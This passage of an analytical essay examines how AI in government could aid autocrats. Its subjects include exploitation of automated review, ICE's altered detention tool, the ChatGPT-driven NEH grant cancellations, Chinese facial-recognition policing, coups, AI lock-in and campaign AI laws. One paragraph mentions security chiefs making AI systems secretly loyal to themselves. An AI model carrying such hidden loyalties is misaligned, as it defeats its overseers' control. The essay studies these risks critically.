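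To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Tarvia, the hypothetical country of President Renn, sends 60% of its official decisions through AI review. Let μ₀ = 0.05, η = 1 and F₀ = 0.4e^(−3s).

| Codification (s) | Chance that open abuse succeeds | Chance that contested actions succeed | Total chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 5% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 16% | 21% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 7% | 34% | 38% |
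| 1 | 2% | 48% | 49% |

The total is lowest when s is about 0.3. Full codification almost eliminates open abuse but leaves Tarvia slightly worse off than no codification. These figures apply only if an autocrat takes over. If the chance of that were 10%, the risk at a codification of 0.6 would be about 4%.

If Tarvia tolerates a 25% chance that contested actions succeed under an autocrat, the right-hand side of the threshold condition is 0.288. With codification at 0.6, AI can then review at most about 40% of decisions, and Tarvia is well over that limit.

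The lesson depends heavily on η. If it were 0.2 instead of 1, full codification would cut the total risk from 43% to 17%. Peterson does not estimate η for any real government, so the model cannot show whether a particular country has too many rules or too few. Codification could also settle some of the contested cases, leaving fewer for an autocrat to exploit. Peterson accepts that if this happened fast enough, the second result would no longer hold.

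Other simplifications probably make the model too optimistic. It treats each decision point as separate, but agencies often share software, so a tactic that works in one agency may work in others. And an autocrat who gradually weakens the courts with contested actions would then find it easier to break the law openly.

### Why adoption is hard to undo

In the second stage of the model, agencies choose x and s to make the following as large as possible:

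λG − C − δΩF.

The pressure to modernise might rise in a budget crisis, and when it does, agencies automate more. If safeguards stay the same, the added automation can push a country past the threshold at which democracy fails, even though nobody intends any harm.

The crisis may pass, but later governments do not start again from nothing. Peterson assumes that they keep the AI system and its records and try only to make the approval criteria less useful to insiders. Let g be the amount of repair that would bring the country back to the threshold. The amount that a sensible government chooses, u, then satisfies

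0 < u < g

if the first step of repair is worth its cost but the last steps needed are not. Tarvia would have to reduce the standardisation that helps insiders from 0.6 to about 0.4. If it stopped at 0.5, contested actions would still have a 30% chance of success.

Under the paper's formula, the political value of repair rises slightly as the work goes on, although Peterson writes that it falls. In Tarvia, going from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers the chance of abuse by 4.1 points, and going from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers it by 4.4. Repair would therefore stop early only if its drawbacks, including lost efficiency, grew faster than its political value.

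A new government may well keep the automated systems it inherits. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) notes that officials often have reasons to defend an automated decision system even as evidence of harm mounts, since admitting its faults can mean replacing a whole infrastructure. But the paper also mentions the Dutch movement against SyRI, a program that combined government records to look for welfare fraud. Campaigners sued, and a court stopped the program in 2020.

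### How far governments have automated decisions

The United States requires federal agencies to publish lists of their AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact. This category covers AI that is the main basis for significant decisions or affects people's rights or safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

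Most American agencies are probably still far from the kind of automation in Peterson's regulator example. Nearly 60% of the AI uses on agencies' lists whose stage is known were pilots or not yet running, and many of the rest handle back-office work. But the lists are a poor measure of how much government work is automated, because one system may decide a handful of cases or several million. The lists are also self-reported and leave out AI work by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit that President Trump created in 2025 to cut spending.

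Government departments are under pressure to adopt AI. The White House has told them to remove red tape that slows them down, and its AI action plan says the country must "Build, Baby, Build!" More than 85% of the high-impact uses already running lacked some of the required information about testing, monitoring or appeals. This fits Peterson's prediction that adoption will outpace safeguards, though an agency may have tested a system without reporting it.

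The Trump administration also inherited the rules for deciding which uses need extra scrutiny. Under President Biden, these covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the new rules cover AI that is the "principal basis" for one. Of the 207 uses flagged in 2024 that Brookings could match with 2025 entries, agencies kept 175 in the stricter category and downgraded 32, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. The change was modest, but it points to a simpler danger than the one in Peterson's model, which is that a new government may be able to move a boundary without having to learn where it lies.

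### A detention program that stopped recommending release

The closest real case of a new government using an inherited system for its own ends predates today's language models. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a scoring program since 2012 to help decide whether to detain the people it arrests. The program weighed the risk that a person would flee or endanger others, then recommended detention, recommended release, or referred the case to a supervisor.

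On 5 June 2017, less than five months after Trump first took office, ICE altered its risk assessment program so that it never recommended release. The program also began referring two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors and recommending detention in more than nine cases out of ten. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and after the change and found that the share of people released fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers overrode the program only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they chose release.

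Elected governments are entitled to change detention policy. The Department of Homeland Security said it had altered ICE's risk assessment tool to fit a presidential order, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The tool had not been neutral under the previous president either. Evans and Koulish (2020), the first researchers to obtain the algorithm, concluded in *Manipulating Risk* that political preferences drove it, and *The Human Factor* records that ICE had gone through 19 versions of the tool between 2012 and 2016. Even so, the 2017 version shows that a government can halve the number of releases by editing software, without persuading officers one by one.

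The case also weakens Peterson's contrast between human and automated agencies, because the officers largely followed the program's recommendations. Before 2017 they had overridden well over half of its recommendations to release people, but almost none of its recommendations to detain them. Hausman suggests that this may reflect their lack of independence. Judges in criminal cases, who don't answer to a supervisor in the same way, have been much more willing to reject such advice, and in one study they overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. Keeping people in the process may therefore offer little protection unless they can safely reject the recommendations.

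Outsiders took time to learn of the change and longer to obtain a remedy. The public found out in 2018 through a Reuters report, according to The Intercept (2020). Detainees in New York brought a class action in 2020 and won a preliminary injunction. Their lawyers returned to court that December, months after the order. According to their motion, published by the civil liberties group NYCLU (2020), an ICE witness had testified that the agency had not identified any policy to change in response to the order, and ICE was still using the altered program. The case eventually ended in a settlement that guarantees a fair release assessment, Nguyen reported for the Davis Vanguard.

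### Two officials and a chatbot

In 2025, officials of a new government misused AI that they had brought with them. After Trump ordered agencies to stop funding work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship, rated how closely each active grant related to DEI and similar subjects. Two DOGE officials with no experience of grant-making then took over. The federal court ruling in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) describes what they did.

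One of the officials rechecked grants that the staff had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and asked whether it related "at all" to DEI, without defining the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a project on ancient Jewish writings and one on how the plastics industry influenced building codes. The officials read none of the original applications. About three weeks after they first met the agency's leaders, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million.

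The speed supports Peterson's point about numbers of people. Proposals to the agency normally pass through expert panels, staff and a national council before the chair decides. Cancellations were rare, and a senior official could recall only a couple in about two decades there. Two outsiders with a chatbot replaced most of that judgment, but they bypassed the inherited review rather than studying it and learning how to satisfy it.

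Records helped to expose them. The spreadsheet preserved the question to ChatGPT and its answers, and the plaintiffs obtained further documents and sworn testimony, according to the American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026). The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected this argument, and SDNY Blog quotes her as concluding that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument".

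On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the mass cancellation was unconstitutional and that the DOGE officials had no legal authority to carry it out. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. The agency has begun restoring the grants, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026).

So courts can review automated decisions in bulk, at least when the same faulty method produced all of them. Peterson's autocrat would be harder to challenge this way, because each action would have its own reasons and would have passed an official review. The ruling also came late, 13 months after the cancellations, when some scholars' grant periods had already ended. Even when courts rule against the government, they may be unable to make it pay. In August 2026 a federal appeals court blocked a freeze on thousands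 of environmental and infrastructure grants but said that agencies could not be forced to pay them out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*).

Neither case involved a government that learned by trial and error how to get harmful actions through an inherited AI review. Every step of such abuse would look lawful, making it hard to recognise, so the lack of a known example is only weak evidence against it. Peterson predicts that after a change of government, contested actions that pass official review should be more common in agencies that have automated more widely, especially where insiders get quick feedback on their proposals. The effect should be weaker where AI only gives advice. The paper does not test these predictions.

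### Peterson's design advice

Peterson does not want governments to give up records or standard procedures. The advice is to keep what helps outsiders check decisions while limiting what insiders can learn from the review:

- Political leaders should be able to submit only a limited number of versions of a proposal in a given period.
- The body that evaluates proposals should be separate from the one that carries them out, so that feedback is harder to turn into action.
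- Courts and other independent bodies should be able to reverse abuses quickly, before they have lasting effects.

These measures reduce η, and they matter more as automation spreads. If Tarvia halved η to 0.5, AI could review about 79% of its decisions, instead of 40%, before the country crossed its threshold. But the measures need money, independent staff and often new laws, so they take longer to build than the software does to install, and governments that wait for a scandal may act too late.

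The model also assumes that safeguards stay in place when the new government arrives, but a determined leader might dismiss the evaluators or change their instructions. Peterson lists the weakening of safeguards over time as a subject for further work. A limit on the number of proposals would not have stopped ICE from editing its own program. Hausman suggests making such changes public, like any other policy change. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government*, Canada already requires an impact assessment detailing the risks and benefits of automated systems that make administrative decisions about citizens.

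Peterson would judge each reform by how it would work under a future leader who wanted to abuse it. A log that auditors can read but political appointees cannot alter would do well by this standard. If all ministries shared one set of approval criteria, and any minister's office could test proposals against it, that reform would do badly even if it made the government faster and its decisions more consistent.

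## Whether AI would make authoritarian rule last

An autocrat who controls the courts and the administration can still lose power. Allies may turn on the ruler, mass protests may break out, an election may go wrong, and every ruler eventually dies. AI would make authoritarian rule last longer if it protected the regime against these threats, but it would probably protect against some better than others.

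In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders in office between 1946 and 2008 who lost power by unconstitutional means, excluding natural deaths and lawful successions. The cause was clear in 303 cases.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by regime insiders, military or civilian | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
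| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Long-serving leaders face different dangers from new ones. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied autocrats who had ruled for at least 20 years and were in power after the Cold War. Death in office ended 31% of their tenures, revolts 24% and coups 10%. By that stage, most had removed any ally strong enough to replace them. AI that exposed plots would therefore help new rulers most, while AI that stopped protests would be more useful to long-serving ones.

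### Losing an election

Leaders who are still dismantling a democracy most often leave because of elections. In *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*, Corrales and Stokes (2026) identified 27 cases of democratic erosion in 22 countries since 1999. In 20 of them, the leader left without completing the move to authoritarian rule. Six of these leaders, including Viktor Orbán, lost elections, and term limits stopped another six. Fifteen of the 20 successors halted or reversed the decline. Only Nicaragua and Venezuela became consolidated authoritarian states.

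This record looks much better than V-Dem's, in which more than half of the democracies now in decline have already broken down. This is mainly because V-Dem counts a democracy as broken down even if its leaders can still lose an election, as in Hungary under Fidesz.

AI could make it harder to vote out an authoritarian ruler by making it harder for the opposition to organise. In the Gambia, Yahya Jammeh lost the 2016 election after 22 years in power because opposition parties had enough freedom to unite behind one candidate, Adam Barrow. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found similar openings in several other countries where long-serving leaders fell. A government that used AI to read the opposition's messages and identify its donors and volunteers could stop it from uniting early on and still hold the election. Ordinary voters would be harder to control, because a ruler cannot easily punish half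 the country for how it voted. Turnout surged in the six defeats that Corrales and Stokes describe.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI helps a regime control protest comes from China, where the police use facial recognition to identify people at demonstrations and track them afterwards. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts. About 28,000 of the contracts were purchases by security agencies from facial-recognition companies.

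Local police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. Places with the most unrest therefore tend to have the most AI, so simply comparing places with and without it would make the technology look as if it fails to reduce unrest or even increases it.

The four researchers got around this problem with the weather. On days when there was unrest somewhere else in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain helped predict whether a prefecture, a district the size of a large city and its surroundings, would have unrest too. The researchers could then ask whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, their equation is

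U = β₁A + β₂W + β₃(W × A) + controls.

U is unrest, W measures how favourable the weather is to unrest, and A is the stock of facial recognition that the police had bought by the previous quarter. All three are in standard deviations from the average. The estimates were 0.92 for β₂ and −0.23 for β₃. In a prefecture with an average stock of facial recognition, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less.

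High-resolution cameras made the AI more effective. A combined stock of cameras and AI one standard deviation above average cut the effect of the weather by more than half, from 0.91 to 0.34. Cameras alone had no clear effect. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies also had no clear effect, so the result does not simply reflect richer or better-run local governments.

In two of the four versions of the analysis, the estimate for AI without cameras is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. The data on unrest come from news reports, which the state can censor, although Beraja and colleagues found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. They do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. A technology that prevents a quarter of weather-related local unrest might not stop a nationwide movement. But if large movements grow out of small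 protests, it might matter more than that figure suggests.

Repression also helped the industry that supplied it. Within two years of winning a security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, companies had produced about ten more software products than would otherwise be expected, a rise of 49%, and many of these were for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a follow-up by the same team, found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. The Insider reports that Russia, Iran, North Korea, Turkey and Belarus are also building AI into their systems of control.

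A regime that can identify protesters still needs people willing to stop them. In Romania in December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his forces to disperse a crowd of about 100,000 in Bucharest. As protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days he was under arrest. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that surveillance does not remove this weakness, because the people who carry out a regime's orders can shirk, defect or disobey. Chinese police forces hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs. This suggests that AI can replace some patrols, but officers still have to make the arrests. A regime would still depend on people's obedience unless it had machines that could use force themselves.

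### The errors of a prediction system

Governments would like AI to identify future opponents before they act. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that rulers who try this face a "calibration dilemma". Any system that scores people by risk needs a threshold for flagging them. A low threshold flags many harmless people, who may become angry, but raising it to spare them means missing more real opponents.

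The dilemma is severe because serious opponents are rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 10 million are ready to organise a revolt.

| Threshold | Organisers flagged | Other people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Low (flags 90% of organisers and 5% of others) | 900 | 500,000 |
| Medium (60% and 0.5%) | 600 | 50,000 |
| High (30% and 0.05%) | 300 | 5,000 |

In a population of about 10 million that included 1,000 organisers, even a system that identified 95% of the organisers and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 10,000 harmless people along with 950 organisers.

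Anastasopoulos and Lian expect rulers to swing between the two kinds of error, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Chinese officials who must prevent unrest in their area have reason to tighten controls and to manipulate the figures they report. When the controls provoke a backlash, the central government loosens them abruptly. The article's main example is the end of China's "zero covid" policy. After nearly three years of lockdowns, protests broke out across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced its broadest relaxation of the rules.

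The example fits the theory only loosely, because the lockdowns applied to whole cities and people were angrier about the policy than about an algorithm's mistakes. Xinjiang, in western China, is a harder case for the theory. Leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 show that a police data platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to detention camps. A regime can evidently tolerate a great many false alarms when they fall on a minority that the rest of the country does not defend.

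Better AI could also make false alarms less damaging to a ruler. The dilemma is most severe if the police punish everyone the system flags. If language models could read the messages of 10,000 flagged people and rule out most of them, the police could use a low threshold for flagging without provoking much anger. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that no update will remove the trade-off, but the errors may become small enough for a ruler to tolerate.

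Part of the power of surveillance comes from what people believe about it. *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, the University of Georgia's summary of the article, describes what Anastasopoulos and Lian call the "panopticon bluff", in which citizens who think the state sees everything censor themselves even if the system works badly. They become less afraid once they learn that a mask or a coded phrase can defeat it. Coded phrases may stop working, however, since newer models are better at understanding them.

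#### Frightened people as a source of data

Repression can also spoil the data that AI learns from. People who fear punishment stop writing what they think, so a model trained on their posts learns little about real opposition. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the summary of a paper on this "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" by the political scientist Eddie Yang. In an experiment with data on Chinese censorship, Yang found that AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. Its accuracy fell further in crises, when people suddenly said what they believed, and adding more data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem.

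So the AI is least reliable when the regime most needs it. Rulers had trouble getting reliable information long before computers, because advisers who fear a leader report what the leader wants to hear. Fidesz may have similarly believed its own media. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think this problem helps explain why long-serving personal rulers make mistakes that set off street protests.

AI might reduce the problem by using data that people cannot easily fake, such as records of their movements, purchases and private calls. But these data are a better guide to what people do now than to what they would do if they thought the regime was about to fall. The officials who run the system may also adjust its reports to please their superiors. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) also dispute the assumption that AI gives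 autocracies a one-sided advantage.

### Coups and the struggle for the controls

Rulers can rarely govern alone, so they share power with generals, party officials or rich supporters. Svolik points out that no independent court can enforce these power-sharing agreements. The allies can protect themselves only by threatening to remove the ruler, and they can never be sure that an attempt would succeed. A ruler can exploit their hesitation by taking power a little at a time. After enough successful steps, the allies are too weak to resist, as Stalin's were after the purges of the 1930s. Few dictators get that far, because most have allies who can still remove them.

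AI could help more authoritarian rulers stay in power. A ruler who can monitor generals' calls and meetings is more likely to discover a plot, and one who needs fewer officers and officials has fewer people to keep satisfied. AI may also create new allies who depend on the ruler. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, sees signs of this in China. One of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads a new commission that oversees science and technology, and the state has promoted AI companies that share Xi's priorities while disciplining entrepreneurs who are more independent. If the heads of the promoted companies owe their success to Xi, he can rely less on the established elite. Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this has gone.

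A ruler who no longer depends on the old elite could stay in power longer without becoming more brutal. Kaire studied autocracies that opened their economies and found that about half became more repressive. He argues that rulers with strong elites cracked down on people outside the elite to reassure those inside it who felt threatened by the reforms, and that rulers with weak elites had less need to do this. If AI weakened a ruler's allies, it would remove one motive for repression, but it would also weaken the people most likely to end one-man rule.

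But AI also gives plotters a bigger prize. Suppose that a plotter gains V if a coup succeeds and loses F if it fails, and that s is the chance of success. The coup is worth attempting when

s × V > (1 − s) × F, or s > F / (V + F).

If the value of winning power (V) is 10 and the loss from a failed attempt (F) is 20, a plotter needs a 67% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. If the winner would also take over an automated security force that obeys its controller without question, and this raises V to 60, a 25% chance is enough. AI makes the ruler safer only if it reduces a plotter's chance of success by more than it reduces the chance the plotter needs.

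The people who manage the AI system, such as the head of the security service or the chief engineer, would be best placed to turn it against the ruler. They might make it secretly loyal to themselves, as Davidson and colleagues describe. Dictators have traditionally protected themselves by having several security services watch one another. A ruler could divide control of the AI in the same way, but each person given a share of control would become another powerful person whose support the ruler needed.

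The risk of a coup might be especially high as an army adopts AI, because generals who see that machines will soon replace their troops have a reason to act while the troops still obey them. A ruler who survived that period could be very secure against coups, which have removed more dictators than all other unconstitutional causes combined. AI could therefore extend authoritarian rule more by protecting rulers from their allies than by controlling crowds, though no study has yet measured its effect on coups.

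### What happens when the ruler dies

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside argued in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that AI could keep a regime in power after its leader dies. They wrote that totalitarian regimes have often fallen at moments of weakness, such as a dictator's death, but that AI systems, which are hard to kill, could give the leadership more continuity than any person can.

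Research on autocracies gives little support to the historical part of this claim. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, concluded that most changes of leader create an opportunity for a change of regime, but that death in office does not. According to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), 87% of the 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012 left behind a regime that survived at least through the following year. Regimes survived less often after other kinds of exit, such as coups. Only about en regimes failed to survive that long after a dictator's death in office, so AI could have preserved few additional regimes in these cases.

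The comparison does not prove that a leader's death makes a regime stable. Uprisings and civil wars often aim to destroy the regime, while a ruler who dies of natural causes in office was usually secure already. The inner circle also has a strong motive to agree quickly on a successor who will protect their positions. Still, if regimes usually survive even an unplanned death, AI could not do much to improve their chances of surviving a succession.

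A ruler's death affects how harshly a regime governs more than whether it survives. After Stalin died, Nikita Khrushchev relaxed the system of terror in the Soviet Union. After Mao Zedong died, Deng Xiaoping let people in China return to fairly normal lives and began to introduce markets. The Communist Party stayed in power in both countries. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression generally eases in the five years after an autocrat leaves, especially one who had ruled for 20 years or more. AI could prevent this easing if it kept enforcing a dead ruler's orders and reported any official who disobeyed them.

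A ruler would find it hard to arrange for AI to keep his policies in place after he is gone. Autocrats usually avoid naming an heir, because the heir can gather supporters and take over early. In 2019, after 29 years in power, Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan tried to control his succession by making Kassym-Jomart Tokayev president while continuing to chair the security council himself. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested the head of the intelligence service, a former ally of Nazarbayev. A ruler who gave an heir control of the AI would run the same risk, with more at stake. If he gave control to nobody, he would have to rely on the system to identify the right successor and resist every official who wanted to reprogram it. Khrushchev and Deng chose to depart from Stalin's and Mao's policies, and a successor with access to the AI could likewise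 choose to rewrite its instructions.

### The argument for permanent rule

Some writers think advanced AI could keep a regime in place for thousands of years or longer. The economist Bryan Caplan made an early version of the argument in a chapter on totalitarianism, the kind of authoritarian rule that tries to control almost every part of life. In extracts published by Econlib (2005), he asks whether totalitarian states have been short-lived by nature or by luck. He thinks the answer depends mainly on succession, since new leaders tend to lose faith in the system, partly because they can see how much better people live in freer countries. Under a totalitarian world government, leaders would have no freer countries to compare their own system with. In a later extract on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that such a government will arise within the next thousand years and then last for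 at least a thousand more.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out how AI could make such permanence possible in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They consider AI that can do everything relevant at least as well as people can. Their argument needs four premises:

1. AI can do all the work of governing and defending a state, so the regime no longer depends on people who age, die or change their minds.
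2. The regime can store its goals exactly and for as long as it likes.
3. The AI systems pursue those goals faithfully, even in situations that nobody foresaw.
4. No outside power can overthrow the regime.

The second premise is the most secure, because computers can correct errors by comparing copies. Suppose that each copy of a file has a chance p of becoming corrupted before the next check. If there are three copies and the majority decides, the chance that at least two are corrupt is

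3p² − 2p³.

When p is 1%, this is about 0.03%. With five copies it falls to about 0.001%. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Extra copies offer no protection against a flaw that they all share from the start.

Lasting for thousands of years requires extraordinary security. If a regime has a chance h of falling in any given year, its chance of surviving for T years is

(1 − h)^T.

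| Yearly risk of falling | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

If AI cut a regime's yearly risk of falling from 5% to 1%, its expected life would rise from 20 years to 100. That would be a disaster for the people living under it, but the regime would almost certainly not last a thousand years. To make it permanent, AI would have to prevent nearly all the ways it could fall at the same time, and keep preventing them.

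The third premise is doubtful, since a small misunderstanding of a ruler's wishes could grow over centuries as circumstances changed. But research might solve that problem, and the solution could then be copied. The fourth premise is the weakest, because a regime would have to gain and keep supremacy over rivals who also used AI. Finnveden and colleagues do not predict that one will, and their strongest claim applies only if most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up a common institution and give it the means to defend itself. Caplan warns that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes could prepare the way for totalitarianism.

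In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours puts the chance of such an outcome below 1%, based on a calculation it calls highly simplified. This estimate and Caplan's are informed guesses, because such an outcome has never occurred.

Rivals do not always remove a regime, even a weak and hated one. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son. Nuclear weapons now make attacking North Korea extremely dangerous. With AI, several such regimes might deter one another and survive for generations without any of them ruling the world. Over much longer periods, even a small danger from outside adds up. If a regime could fall only through defeat in war, and the risk of that were 0.5% a year, it would have a 61% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years.

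## Rules for campaigns and elections

It is easier to protect voters' ability to remove a government before it turns authoritarian than after. Campaign rules apply at that early stage and affect incumbents' chances of winning. But the politicians who won the last election usually write these rules, so a rule on AI may help challengers or protect the incumbents who wrote it.

### Vacarelu's remedies

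Vacarelu wants parliamentary parties to consider a moratorium on the newest AI tools in campaigns, so that AI does not keep the ranking of parties from changing. He also wants electoral law to give small parties a better chance of reaching voters and to specify which uses of AI it permits. Election authorities would need trained staff, and some prosecutors would need to learn how to investigate abuses. Until people understand AI better, he would restrict it in domestic politics and keep it for defence against other states.

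Vacarelu predicts that small parties will lead the push for limits on AI, because their politicians will see that large parties can get it more easily. Vacarelu expects these politicians to form coalitions in parliament to block or reduce its use.

Small parties could hardly have led American lawmaking on AI in elections, because Democrats and Republicans hold almost every seat in state legislatures. Gueorguieva and colleagues count 26 states that passed laws on AI content in elections between 2019 and 2025, 22 of them in 2024 or 2025. The 26 include Republican strongholds such as Texas and Alabama and Democratic ones such as California and New York.

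Montana fits the prediction most closely. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026) reports that the main sponsor of the state's 2025 law was Janet Ellis, a Democrat in a legislature with a Republican majority. Even there, the bill needed Republican votes. In California, the governor pushed for a law. In July 2024 a YouTuber posted a parody of Kamala Harris, then the vice president, with an AI imitation of her voice. Two days later Governor Gavin Newsom, a fellow Democrat, wrote that such a video "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks, according to WORLD's *California ruling protects deepfake satire*.

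Large parties have their own reasons to want limits on AI in campaigns. Their leaders are famous, so they are tempting targets for imitation, and their staff can already do the work that AI would do for a newcomer. A small party that relies on cheap AI, like Japan's Team Mirai, has more reason to oppose a moratorium than to demand one.

South Korea has come closest to trying a moratorium. Since January 2024 it has banned realistic AI-made images, sound and video from campaigning in the 90 days before an election, even if labeled. Offenders face up to seven years in prison. The two largest parties held about nine in ten seats in the parliament that passed the law. The opposition won the parliamentary election in April 2024 and the presidential election in June 2025, so the ban did not stop voters from defeating those in power. This is weak evidence about the ban's effect, however, because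 the second election followed President Yoon's removal over his attempt to impose martial law. The ban also still lets campaigns use AI to choose which voters to contact.

### What the American laws have changed

Of the 26 state laws, 24 require a label on certain AI content, and two, in Texas and Minnesota, prohibit it. Most cover only deceptive material, and most apply only for a set period before the vote, typically 90 days. Penalties range from a fine of up to $1,000 per violation in Utah to up to five years in prison in Mississippi. A rich campaign can treat a $1,000 fine as an advertising cost. The threat of prison may deter a volunteer without a lawyer more than a party that employs lawyers.

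Gueorguieva and colleagues compared candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, using candidates elsewhere to account for the general rise in AI use. Across all offices, they found no association between the laws and the amount of AI content. Candidates for federal office had somewhat less AI content when a law applied, by 0.035 on the study's transformed scale (margin of error from 0.005 to 0.064). Candidates for state and municipal office showed no clear difference.

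The researchers warn that the federal result does not prove that the laws changed anyone's behaviour. It could also be due to chance, because it was the only clear result among the separate comparisons for federal, state and municipal candidates. In a simpler analysis in the same paper, by contrast, states that require labels had about 6% more AI content and states with prohibitions had 15% more, perhaps because legislators acted where AI was already spreading fastest.

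Hardly any campaign labels its AI content voluntarily. Among more than 12,000 samples of text from campaign websites, the researchers found one statement that the site contained AI content. They also checked 505 posts on X with images that their detector had flagged, and neither the candidate nor the platform had labeled any of them. The candidates may not have broken the law, because most of the laws cover only deceptive content and the detector may have wrongly flagged many of the images. But voters can't learn much from labels if almost nobody uses them.

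Candidates have a good reason not to label their AI content. In a 2026 experiment by Matthew Dempsey, which Gueorguieva and colleagues cite, voters who saw that a campaign had used AI rated the candidate as less authentic and less trustworthy. A rule requiring labels on all AI content would therefore most hurt the candidates who use AI most, who in the United States tend to be challengers. The narrower laws on deceptive content avoid much of this problem, but they cover little of what campaigns do with AI.

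Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that campaigns should instead itemise their spending on AI and say what they used it for. This would reveal back-office uses, which labels cannot do, and would not attach a warning to the candidate's message. The spending reports would still miss the use of free tools. The paperwork would also be a greater burden for a campaign with two employees than for one with fifty, unless the law exempted small sums.

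### Court rulings on the state laws

Courts have already cut back several of these laws under the US constitution's protection of free speech. California's law banned deceptive AI content about candidates, elected officials and voting in the months around an election, and let anyone who received such content sue. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a case brought by the maker of the Harris parody.

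Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from political fakes, but found that it could have done so while restricting less speech. The law punished only content that might harm a candidate or undermine confidence in the result. Candidates could publish altered material about themselves if they labelled it, while other people faced stricter rules. An incumbent could have used AI to look heroic, while a critic who used it to mock the incumbent risked a lawsuit.

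Earlier the same month, Mendez had struck down a second California law, which would have made social media platforms remove fakes of candidates when users reported them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The state has appealed that decision. In January 2026 another federal judge overturned Hawaii's law, which banned recklessly distributing deceptive media that risked "harming the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026).

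Montana's law shows who is likely to use such rules. A political committee run by Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, sent mailers with photographs of candidates altered to show them with pride flags and buttons, and accused them of using taxpayers' money to push a "woke agenda". Those who complained to the state regulator included Eric Albus, a sitting Republican representative running for the state senate, and Jennifer Carlson, a former legislator, according to Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*. In *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), the committee's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say that it used the mailers to criticise legislators' voting records. A first-time candidate has no voting record to attack, so a law against unflattering AI images will tend to shield people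 who have held office.

The regulator decided in August 2026 that the mailers were satire and said it would dismiss three complaints, according to the same lawyers. In September a federal judge found the law likely unconstitutional and barred Montana from enforcing it against Bartel and the committee during the election, as Lutey reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (2026). The critics won, but they needed lawyers and several months. A challenger with less support might have stopped sending the mailers after the first complaint.

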